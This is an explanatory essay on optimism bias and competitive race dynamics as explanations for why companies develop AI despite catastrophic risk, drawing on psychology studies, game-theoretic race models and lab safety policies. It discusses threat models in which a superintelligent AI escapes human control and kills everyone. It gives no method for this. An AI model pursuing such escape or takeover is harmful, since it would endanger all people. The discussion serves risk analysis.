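# Optimism bias about catastrophic risk and its role in decisions to develop AI

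## What optimism bias is and how it is measured

Optimism bias, also called unrealistic optimism or optimistic bias, is the tendency to rate good outcomes as more likely, or bad outcomes as less likely, than the available evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, mostly by asking people about divorce, illness, accidents and money.

Optimism bias matters for AI development because some researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a civilisation, up to and including human extinction. The people who run and finance frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have to judge how likely that is. If optimism bias leads them to underestimate the risk, they may build systems they would otherwise not build.

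The bias is a fault in what people believe, but participants in these studies may not believe what they tell researchers. The philosopher Owen Flanagan has argued that such statements express hopes. Someone who says "I won't get divorced" may only mean that she wants the marriage to last and thinks it can, and that hope involves no error. Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017), in *What is unrealistic optimism?*, reply that people act on these statements as they act on beliefs, for example by going without health insurance or signing prenuptial agreements that will hurt them in a divorce. That seems right for private life but less clearly right for a company founder on a stage, because listeners can't tell from the words alone whether the founder's optimism is a belief, a hope or a sales pitch.

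### Temperament, overconfidence and the planning fallacy

Psychologists use the term dispositional optimism for a generally hopeful outlook, which they measure with questionnaires that don't ask for forecasts of specific events. Someone who expects a good day need not be making a mistake, but someone who puts their lifetime chance of a car accident well below what their driving and the accident statistics support shows optimism bias. Klein's review of the health research, *Optimistic Bias*, reports only a weak association between the two. People high in dispositional optimism tend to know more about health threats and to take bad medical news less defensively, while people who underrate their own risk tend to know less and to be more defensive. The same person can also be too optimistic about one event and too pessimistic about another, which *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic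 optimism bias* gives as a reason not to treat the bias as a personality trait. An engineer's general outlook is therefore a poor guide to whether they underrate a particular danger.

Overconfidence is an error about one's own performance or knowledge. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, divide it into three forms, and everyday examples are easy to find:

- Ability: professional golfers typically believe that they sink about 75 percent of six-foot putts, according to figures that Collins, in *Overconfident about overconfidence*, has gathered. The average is closer to 55 percent.
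- Rank: 93 percent of American drivers, in the same collection, rate themselves as better than average.
- Precision: a commuter swears that the drive takes between 40 and 45 minutes, when on a bad day it takes 70. In experiments, the ranges that people are 90 percent sure of contain the true answer as little as half the time, as Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, note.

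A person can make one of these errors without the others. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks people overestimate their own score but wrongly think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their score but wrongly think they did better. Excessive precision can be pessimistic as well as optimistic, since someone who is 99 percent sure of disaster can be just as overprecise as someone who is 99 percent sure that none will come.

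The planning fallacy, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first described, is narrower. It is the tendency to underestimate the time, cost and trouble of one's own project despite knowing how similar projects went. For example, a couple might allow six weeks for a new kitchen even though all their friends' kitchens took three months. They would have made a better estimate by taking the outside view, which means forecasting a project from the record of similar ones rather than from its own plan.

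### Two ways of measuring it

The most direct test compares a forecast with what happened. Dawson (2023), in *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life*, did this with a British household survey that asked people each year whether they would be better off, worse off or about the same in a year's time. Dawson compared each answer with the later change in household income, adjusted for inflation and household size, and counted only rises or falls of more than 5 percent as changes. Of the 247,234 forecasts, made by 36,312 people, 35.03 percent were too optimistic, 33.79 percent were too pessimistic and 31.19 percent were right.

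The gap between the two kinds of error is far too large to be chance in a sample of that size, but it amounts to only about one forecast in eighty. Many errors of both kinds came from people who expected incomes to stay "about the same". That was 63 percent of the answers, but fewer than a quarter of incomes stayed within the 5 percent band. On this evidence, optimism bias about money is small compared with ordinary forecasting error.

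When researchers cannot wait for the outcome, they compare the forecast with a base rate, meaning how often the event happens in the relevant population. Medical researchers can refine this comparison by using large health surveys to build calculators that estimate a person's risk from factors such as age, smoking and cholesterol. They then check whether the person's own estimate is lower than the calculator's. Both methods measure absolute optimism because they compare the person's estimate with the actual risk.

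The other method needs no such yardstick, and the study that founded the field used it. In the late 1970s the psychologist Neil Weinstein gave 258 college students a list of 42 life events and asked them to estimate how far their own chances of each differed from their classmates' chances. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980) reports that, overall, the students rated their own chances above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones, by margins that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. According to Klein, most thought themselves less likely than other students to divorce or develop a drinking problem, and more likely to own a home and live past 80.

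Psychologists use the term "comparative optimism" for this tendency to rate one's own risk below that of similar people. Any one student may be right to think she is safer than her classmates, perhaps because she doesn't drink. But if the students were all accurate, the ratings above and below average should cancel out across the class. The students' ratings did not cancel out, which is the reason for calling the pattern a bias.

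When a rare misfortune falls mostly on a few people, a majority can correctly rate their own risk as below average. Suppose that nine people each have a 1 percent risk of some illness and a tenth has a 51 percent risk. The average risk is 6 percent, and nine of the ten people are below it. Researchers can ask people to compare their risk with that of the average person of their age and sex, or they can ask for a separate estimate of each risk and subtract one from the other. Both methods provide information about the group but can't identify which members are biased. Researchers disagree about whether the tendency to rate one's own risk as below average shows wishful thinking at all, since Kruger and Burrus, in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, produced much of this pattern just by making events rare or common.

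The two measures can also give opposite results for the same person, with one showing optimism and the other pessimism. Jefferson and colleagues give the example of a woman who thinks she is less likely than other women to get breast cancer but still estimates her risk as higher than a risk calculator does. A finding of comparative optimism therefore does not show that people underestimate a danger.

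### Risks that can occur only once

Probabilities are harder to mark right or wrong than plain predictions. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain and it rains, she wasn't necessarily wrong, because unlikely things do happen. To judge her, we need to look at all the days on which she said 10 percent. If it rained on about one in ten of them, her forecasts were good. If it rained on three in ten, she underestimated the chance of rain. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur is called calibration, and measuring it takes many forecasts.

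Jefferson and colleagues make the same point with a die. If a man believes he has a one in two chance of throwing a six, his estimate is wrong even if he throws one. We know this because we know the true odds for a die, but for most events in life we rely on repetition to learn them.

A catastrophe that ends a civilisation can happen only once. Suppose one engineer puts the chance that an AI system will cause such a catastrophe at 1 percent, and a colleague puts it at 20 percent. The company runs the system and nothing happens. The first engineer had given that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.80, so the result favours the first by a ratio of about 1.24. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should now favour the first by about 55 to 45. That is very little evidence to gain from an experiment that risked everyone's life. A catastrophe would have favoured the second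 engineer by 20 to 1, but in the worst case nobody would have survived to learn from it.

There is also no base rate for catastrophe from advanced AI, because we have no record of civilisations that built it and how many of them survived. One can estimate a rate from earlier technologies, but the result depends largely on which ones are included.

Comparison with one's peers fails for a different reason. Extinction would kill everyone, so a lab director's chance of dying in it is the same as her neighbour's. The method does work for comparing organisations. If nearly every lab head said their own lab was less likely than its rivals to cause a disaster, some of them would probably be mistaken. But their answers would not show whether the average risk is one in ten or one in a million.

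A further complication is that a forecast can change what it forecasts. Jefferson and colleagues imagine a man whose actuarial risk of a heart attack is 60 percent and who believes it to be 30 percent. His calm lowers his stress, which reduces the true risk to 50 percent. He never has a heart attack, but he was still too optimistic, because he believed his risk was 30 percent when it was 50. With a technology, pessimism can be what lowers the risk. A loud warning may lead engineers to take precautions that prevent the accident, and afterwards the warning looks like a false alarm.

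Researchers can still examine how people arrive at their estimates. Jefferson and colleagues think it is easier to show that a belief is poorly supported by the evidence its holder had than to show that it is false. For instance, researchers can test whether people change a belief more after good news than after equally informative bad news, which is called asymmetric updating, or check how the same forecasters did on questions that have since been answered. This evidence is indirect, because researchers have to infer a bias they can't measure from one they can, and that inference may fail. This difficulty underlies the dispute about optimism and AI. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent sees a colleague's estimate of 1 percent as denial, while the colleague sees 20 percent as panic, and waiting won't settle who is right until it is too late to matter.

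### Oneself, one's project and the world

"People are too optimistic" can mean at least three things. They may be too optimistic about their own lives, such as their health, marriage or income. Weinstein's students were answering questions of this sort. They may be too optimistic about their own projects, as the couple with the kitchen were. Or they may expect too much of the world at large, such as the economy, the climate or the human species.

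What people expect to happen in general often differs from what they expect to happen to them, as *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* points out. Many people are hopeful about their own lives but gloomy about the world, so evidence of one kind of optimism is not evidence of another. The sense of control may account for part of the difference. Klein reports that the bias is more likely to appear for events that people can control, and people have far more control over their own diet or building site than over the course of history. *Rational Optimism* (2024), a philosophical paper, allows that hopeful expectations can be rational, but finds that broad ones, which would include optimism about the world, are often harder to justify than narrow ones, because the optimist has to be clear about how much the expectation covers and the reasons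 for it.

Catastrophic risk from AI does not fit neatly under any of these headings. A catastrophe would arise from particular companies' projects, be a world event, and kill the forecasters along with everyone else. The direction of a lab director's bias may depend on which question she has in mind. If she asks whether her team's safety tests will work, she is judging a project she partly controls, and the research on plans and control suggests that her estimate will be too optimistic. If she asks whether humanity will survive the century, that research gives little guidance. She could well be too hopeful on the first question and too fearful on the second, and conclude that the technology is dangerous and that her own company should be the one to build it.

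There are three competing views of the role optimism bias plays in decisions to develop AI. One is that it leads developers and investors to underestimate the chance of catastrophe and build systems they otherwise wouldn't. Another is that competition explains these decisions without any mistaken belief, because a company that judges the danger correctly may still build a system if it expects a rival to build it anyway. The third is that exaggerated estimates of the chance of catastrophe mislead people about AI more than optimistic ones do.

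## The view that optimism leads AI developers to underrate catastrophe

Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. Even a greedy company or a reckless government needs a world to enjoy its gains in, so if people do destroy it, they will probably do so by mistake. Yudkowsky (2008) starts from this idea in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* and looks to the psychology of judgement for mistakes that could lead people to misjudge a global catastrophe. He has warned about AI for about twenty years and had a draft of the paper ready in August 2006, when no company was close to building a dangerous system. Others have since applied the idea to AI developers.

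People who think that AI developers underrate the risk of catastrophe blame several mistakes, and optimism bias is only one of them. Yudkowsky's chapter discusses the planning fallacy but otherwise mentions over-optimism only in passing.

### Dangers that nobody remembers

People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Nobody can recall a human extinction, so people may underrate the risk of one. Yudkowsky compares this to people on flood plains, who tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they need to worry about. Similarly, an AI company whose worst accident so far was a leaked database might plan only for a slightly bigger leak.

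But availability doesn't always make people too hopeful. The research that Yudkowsky cites also found that people greatly overestimate how many people die from rare causes, and that their errors follow newspaper coverage. Many people have seen films in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. Some people may underrate the danger because no one remembers an extinction, while others may overrate it because of the films.

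He also argues that people combine probabilities badly. Suppose that a lab's safety plan depends on seven safeguards all working, and each has a 90 percent chance of working. If they fail independently, the chance that all seven work is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, and the chance that at least one fails is about 52 percent. People tend to overestimate the first figure and underestimate the second. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, by the cognitive scientists Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), describes an experiment with the same odds. People could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red. They consistently preferred the first bet, although it was slightly less likely to win.

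Yudkowsky thinks people underrate extinction for this reason, since it could come by any of several routes, including some that nobody has thought of. Reassurances that a technology is safe often depend on several claims at once, and they fail if any one of those claims is false. But a critic could also describe an AI catastrophe as a chain of events in which someone builds a very capable system, its goals are harmful, and every attempt to stop it fails. People who overrate the probability of such chains would then overrate the danger. The marble experiment supports Yudkowsky's case only if there are many routes to disaster, which is a question about AI rather than psychology.

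Very large harms may also numb people. In one study, people asked how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds offered $80 on average, while a separate group asked about 200,000 birds offered $88. Yudkowsky suspects that thinking about extinction puts people into a different frame of mind, in which someone who would never hurt a child says that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He calls this an anecdotal observation and notes that nobody had yet tested it experimentally. Such numbness also differs from optimism bias, because a developer could judge the odds correctly and still feel too little about them to stop.

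People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, even when they know little about the risks. The chapter's most direct evidence of this in AI is Yudkowsky's own history. When he first thought about the subject, he expected more good from AI than from any other technology and did not worry about it at all. After working through the problems in detail, he still expected as much good from it, but his worries had reversed, and the most promising technologies now seemed the hardest to make safe. One man's memory is weak evidence, but many AI developers presumably chose the field because they were excited by what AI could do, so the same tendency could affect them.

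### "Ours is the safe one"

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote about the developers themselves in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, a 2018 passage that he cut from a longer research agenda and published years later. A prospective co-author had asked him to remove it, fearing that academic AI researchers knew too little cognitive science. Critch asks how a team could release a system that nobody can control and that kills everyone. The team might not realise how powerful the system is, or might know this but wrongly believe the system is safe. A mature science of AI safety could guard against both mistakes, but without one, Critch says, developers have to rely on intuition, which is open to bias.

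According to Critch, optimism bias could lead a developer to think her own system is safer than other people's, or to accept that it will hurt some people but never imagine that the harm could reach her.

A developer who believes her organisation's system is safer than others' is showing comparative optimism, and this belief would give her a reason to build. If she thinks that somebody will build advanced AI anyway and that her version will be the safest, building it looks to her like a precaution.

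It is less clear that the experiments support the idea that developers expect to be spared. Critch says that a catastrophe that kills the developers falls "squarely in the domain of optimism bias", but the studies he cites are about cancer, divorce and car accidents, which happen only to some people. Extinction would kill everyone, so a developer can't expect it and also expect to survive.

Critch lists other biases, which he chose because the experiments behind them had replicated well. People overestimate their control over events. They persist with failing projects because of what they have already spent, and software teams seem especially prone to this. They also grow to like things they see often, an effect that one review found reliable across 208 experiments. Critch infers that a team that has worked with a system for two years may trust it partly because it is familiar, though liking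 something is different from judging it safe. He accepts that people can also overestimate a technology's risks, but he saw no sign that this was holding AI back.

### Founders who expect to succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) set out the psychological argument at greater length in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, they claim that a superintelligent AI made with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. The supplement is about why anyone is trying to build one if that is so. They think competition is part of the answer, but not the biggest part.

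People who hold this view first point out that inventors sometimes kill or injure themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded, and the engineer Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. We can't infer from a few cases how often this happens, but they show that wanting to live doesn't always make an inventor careful.

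People who expect a venture to succeed are more likely to attempt it, so it's unsurprising when the head of a bold start-up overrates its chances. Yudkowsky and Soares say that in 2015 some people already thought controlling a superintelligence might be as hard as launching a rocket, and that none of those people founded OpenAI. They had spoken to many of the people who now run the leading labs, and say almost all of those leaders had seen the arguments for danger. Yudkowsky and Soares were on one side of those conversations, so their account of who believed what isn't neutral.

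These founders are also doing something for the first time. An experienced builder who says that one in five of her bridges runs late may be working from records, but a first-time builder who gives the same figure while dismissing engineers' letters about the retaining walls is guessing. Yudkowsky and Soares think the heads of AI labs resemble the first-time builder, because they have an appealing general idea of why safety won't be much trouble but no detailed plan for the known problems.

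People can make this mistake even on modest projects. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes a study in which psychology students nearing the end of a year-long thesis estimated when they would hand it in if everything went as badly as it possibly could. On average, they finished a week later than that. A late thesis does little harm, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence has to be safe on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

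### The comparison with bridges

Yudkowsky and Soares infer that AI researchers have grown used to high estimates of the risk to the whole human race, because they discuss them in casual conversation. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent. Engineers generally design a bridge so that the chance of serious structural failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000, and even Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times that limit. If engineers expected a bridge to have a 10 percent chance of killing even one person, the government would close it at once.

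Anaesthetists once grew used to a risk in a similar way. By the 1950s anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. Anaesthetists considered this low because surgical complications were more common. In the 1980s they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards and cut deaths to about a hundredth of the earlier rate.

The bridge comparison makes AI developers look reckless, but it doesn't show that they are optimistic, because someone can accept a huge risk without underrating it. To show optimism, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the odds of catastrophe to be worse than the executives say, and their book argues that this is the case. They also answer the objection that bridge engineers calculate their figures while AI researchers give hunches. They reply that a hunch can be too low as easily as too high, and that a field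 with nothing better than hunches has even more reason to worry. This reply is fair, but it leaves open whether these particular hunches are too low.

In 2008, Yudkowsky sensibly advised showing that your opponents have their facts wrong before explaining their psychology. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics project, tried to separate the facts from the psychology when it reviewed the book in 2025. Its reviewers declined to judge whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but agreed that psychological factors were driving developers recklessly forward. Without a view on the risk, though, they can't say whether those developers are too optimistic.

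### Saying it without expecting it

Executives who state high odds of catastrophe and keep developing AI are a puzzle for this view. A few people in the field have suggested that human extinction might be acceptable, which is a disagreement about values rather than a result of optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares think that most of the others don't quite believe what they say. In their view, these executives may find the arguments convincing in the abstract but don't expect a catastrophe the way someone crossing a road expects traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015 a talented executive could attract attention and tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world, without ever having pictured the deaths of friends and their children. They think someone who really expected this would show horror and try desperately to prevent it, and they find that emotion missing.

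Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a guess, and it makes their view harder to disprove, because they can call a founder an optimist if he gives low odds of catastrophe and say he doesn't mean it if he gives high odds. His calm proves little, since surgeons and soldiers also stay calm about deaths they expect. A better test would be whether his private choices, such as how much he saves for retirement, fit the odds he states in public.

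Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, describes a similar gap in himself in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). When he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI, he understood the argument but didn't take in what it meant for his own career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two it had impressed him. By August 2023 he no longer thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and was 90 percent confident that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

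In an interview quoted in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Bengio asked himself why he hadn't thought about the danger before. He answered that it is very hard on the ego to accept that decades of your work might be very dangerous, and that he hadn't wanted to think about it too much. He told TIME in 2023 that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

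This testimony is first-hand and doesn't flatter him. But Bengio also attributes the delay to his belief that human-level AI was far off, and he found the weak systems in his laboratory hard to fear. Many of his colleagues thought the same, and someone with that forecast could set the danger aside without any wishful thinking. Bengio may not be able to tell from memory how much each reason mattered. He did change his mind once he saw what the new systems could do, so if wishful thinking played a part, it only delayed the change. He also warns that he and others on both sides of the debate may be biased.

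### Applying the general research to AI

Neither these writers nor Roy-Stang and Davies measured optimism bias in AI developers, but Roy-Stang and Davies go furthest in explaining how researchers might test for such biases. Their literature review considers how each of about twenty biases could affect people who develop AI or make policy about it.

A good example is the illusion of control, in which people think they can influence events that depend on pure chance. There is some evidence that stress and competition make the illusion worse. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that developers who are racing a rival may therefore overestimate how obedient their systems are and test them too little. They propose an experiment in which people play an online game with several AI partners. One partner follows the player's instructions every time, another 90 percent of the time, and another 80 percent.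 Players rate their control over each partner from 0 to 10, and ratings above the true level of control would show the illusion. Even a clear result would leave some doubt about whether developers have the same illusion, because they know far more about their systems than a player learns from a game.

Roy-Stang and Davies make more cautious claims about optimism than Critch or Yudkowsky do. They found that optimism and pessimism can coexist and vary so much between individuals that general conclusions may not be possible. Their paper therefore gives little support to the claim that optimism bias in particular misleads AI developers.

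### Why the bias would persist

People often learn from their mistakes, so anyone who thinks that developers are too optimistic needs to explain why they stay that way. The proposed explanations are selection, money and pride, lack of feedback, and evolution. They make different predictions, so researchers could test them against each other.

If selection is the cause, founders were optimistic before they started their companies. They should give lower odds of catastrophe than equally well-informed people who considered starting an AI company and decided against it, and their estimates shouldn't change much once they are running one. Worried employees should also be more likely to leave than optimistic ones, which would lower a lab's average estimate of the danger even if nobody there changed their mind.

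Money and pride would change people's estimates of the danger after they join. Ethics Unwrapped repeats Upton Sinclair's observation that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. If money has this effect, a researcher's estimate should fall after she receives shares in the company and rise again after she sells them. She should also give more weight to reassuring safety tests than to alarming ones. Some developers might avoid running tests that could alarm them, since people tend to avoid bad news about their own projects, which Roy-Stang and Davies discuss as the ostrich effect. Pride should produce the same pattern in academics who own no shares, and most of all in those with the longest careers, such as Bengio, who had been in the field since 1986.

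Lack of feedback could sustain the bias even in someone with no stake in the answer. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with a probability of 98 percent and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2 percent. It loses an average of $10.20 each time, yet an investor has better than a one in three chance of making fifty gains in a row. A company that has released many AI systems without a disaster may be in that investor's position, or its systems may be safe. Its record would look the same either way. If lack of feedback is the problem, developers should be well calibrated about results they see quickly, such as a new model's test scores, and badly calibrated about rare failures. A serious near miss should make their estimates more accurate. But feedback may not be enough, since anaesthetists had studied their death rate extensively for years before they thought of trying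 to lower it.

Evolution is the most general of the four explanations. PauseAI points out that people instinctively fear heights, sudden loud noises and big animals with sharp teeth, and that a superintelligent AI triggers none of these fears. If this is right, a 1 percent chance of dying because of an AI system should alarm people less than a 1 percent chance of dying in a fall. In some evolutionary models, natural selection also favours optimism itself. Either way, the bias would be a human trait and should appear in regulators, the public and AI safety researchers as well as in developers. Evolution might then explain why people in general underrate the danger, but not, by itself, why developers would underrate it more than their critics do.

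## The view that competition explains the choices without any mistaken belief

A company can build a dangerous AI system without underestimating the danger. The winner keeps most of the gains if the system works, but everyone bears the harm if it causes a catastrophe, including companies that refused to build one. A company that stops alone gives up its chance of the gains and still faces the danger from its rivals. Fishing crews are in a similar position when a fish stock is collapsing. Every crew may know how few fish are left, but each goes out anyway because another crew will catch whatever it leaves behind.

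If competition is why companies build AI, learning the true odds of catastrophe would do little to change their decisions. To hold back, they would need an agreement or a law that also bound their rivals.

### Models of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

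Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en. When µ and e are both 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five teams would each choose 0.2, giving an 80 percent chance. If enmity (e) fell to 0.5, two teams would take full precautions and there would be no risk.

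Better information can make this race more dangerous. With two teams, and µ and e still at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent once each team knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners.

These results depend heavily on enmity (e). Most people would think a rival's success far better than extinction. If two teams each thought the other's success only a hundredth as bad as extinction, e would be 0.01, and both would take full precautions unless skill hardly mattered (µ below 0.02).

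*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model in which players can act recklessly even if they care far more about survival than about winning. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point they trigger a catastrophe that hits everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions that anyone chooses, so a player who is more careful than a rival becomes less competitive without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players choose the same restrictions, and the most reckless player's preferences determine how loose they are. If a small advantage is nearly certain to decide the contest, all players drop their restrictions altogether, however little the prize is worth compared with survival.

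*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026; University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026) presents another model, in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. The firms believe that being first to AGI is enormously valuable and that AGI might cause a catastrophe. Their resources are limited, so whatever they spend on speed they can't spend on safety. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

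*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which firms invest as fast as possible even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. This happens above a critical market size. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The paper proposes making developers legally liable for harm. No one could sue a company after an extinction, but the same fault could instead cause a smaller disaster, which the company would survive and have to pay for. Because the company can't tell beforehand which would happen, liability could still deter it.

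Extra competitors make a race more dangerous in the Chicago model, but in Polborn's earlier model a race can be most dangerous with only two, because a small cut in safety is less likely to change who wins when there are many competitors. The models show that firms with accurate beliefs could still race. How dangerous a real race would be depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how much a company gains by cutting safety.

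### An example with two labs

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, which the winner collects only if there is no catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 2 percent if both are careful, 6 percent if one races and 10 percent if both race. A lab that races against a careful rival wins 80 percent of the time. If both labs make the same choice, each wins half the time.

The best choice depends on how bad each lab considers a catastrophe. If a lab counts a catastrophe as a loss of 300, its expected result from racing alone is 0.94 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.06 × 300, or 57.2. The table gives a lab's expected result in each situation. In the last column, the lab believes that every risk is a third of its true size.

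| | Loss of 300 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 1,000, risks underrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 43 | 29 | 43 |
| It races, rival careful | 57.2 | 15.2 | 58.4 |
| It is careful, rival races | 0.8 | −41.2 | −0.4 |
| Both race | 15 | −55 | 15 |

With a loss of 300, each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, racing yields 57.2 instead of 43, and if the rival races, it yields 15 instead of 0.8. Both labs therefore race and get 15 each, although they would have got 43 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here even though neither lab is mistaken about the risk.

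With a loss of 1,000, the lab does better by taking care, whatever its rival does. But if the lab believes the risks are a third of their true size, racing looks better again, because the lab expects 15 from a race whose true expected value is −55.

In this example, a lab that counts catastrophe as a loss of less than 655 will race even if it knows the true odds. A lab that underrates the risks threefold will race if it counts the loss as less than about 2,155. Optimism of that size therefore changes the decision only for labs whose loss lies between the two figures.

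Where real developers fall depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, treats a ratio of nine as conservative and 99 as plausible. In the example, these would be losses of 900 and 9,900. A lab that put the loss at 900 would race if it underrated the risks threefold, but one that put it at 9,900 would have to underrate them about thirteenfold. The more a developer values human survival, the harder it is to explain racing without a mistaken belief.

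But developers may not weigh things that way. One reader of the essay replied that superintelligence could let an individual leader live almost forever instead of dying of old age, which would make the prize enormous. Investors can't lose more money than they put in.

The essay also shows how distrust can cause a race. Its author assumes that the first superintelligence settles the outcome, so the chance of doom is the same whether one side builds or both do. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, neither side gains by building alone once that chance exceeds 10 percent, or 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. Above that threshold, each side prefers to pause if the other will. But if the other side will build anyway, each prefers to build too, because doing so adds no danger and gives it a chance of winning.

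Two labs could both judge the danger correctly and want to pause, but still race because neither trusts the other to do so. If their distrust is unjustified, a mistaken belief does explain the race, but the mistake is being too pessimistic about the rival.

Polborn gives a historical case in which the estimate of the risk did matter, even in a race against Nazi Germany. In 1942 American physicists feared that an atomic explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than take that chance. He later decided not to go on if the chance was above about three in a million. The project continued because calculation put the chance slightly lower.

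Polborn calls the idea of such an exact estimate "pure fantasy". Bomb designers sometimes used the wrong model. An early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the force its designers had calculated, because they had wrongly thought one form of lithium in the fuel was relatively inert.

### What companies and their leaders have said

Some developers explain their choices this way. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real. He then came to think that AI development was happening whether or not he joined in. "You can either be a spectator or a participant," he said, and he preferred to participate.

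Yudkowsky and Soares quote this remark in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, along with another in which Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. He had a hopeful forecast as well as a competitive reason, and the two remarks don't show which one motivated him.

Company policies are better evidence, because they commit a company to acting on the reasoning. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing the risks of their AI models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of these frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to how risky a model is compared with competitors' models. OpenAI, for example, allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a system with similarly dangerous abilities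 and weaker safeguards. It would do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promised to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic had a similar clause, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can accurately compare their own safeguards with their rivals'. A company often can't see what safeguards its rivals use, and bias may lead it to overrate its own and underrate theirs. This would be a form of comparative optimism, and it would give the company a reason to relax its safeguards. They add that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

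They also question whether releasing one more risky system adds so little danger. If each system has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, releasing two could double the danger. Polborn's model leaves this out because it assumes that only the least careful player affects the risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, such pauses no longer apply if Anthropic believes it does not lead its competitors.

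Anthropic blames a "collective action problem" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

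This is close to the reasoning in the race models, and it comes from a company that openly discusses catastrophic risk. But a company has an interest in blaming its rivals for a decision that suits it. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of a forecast about its competitors, and that forecast could be biased.

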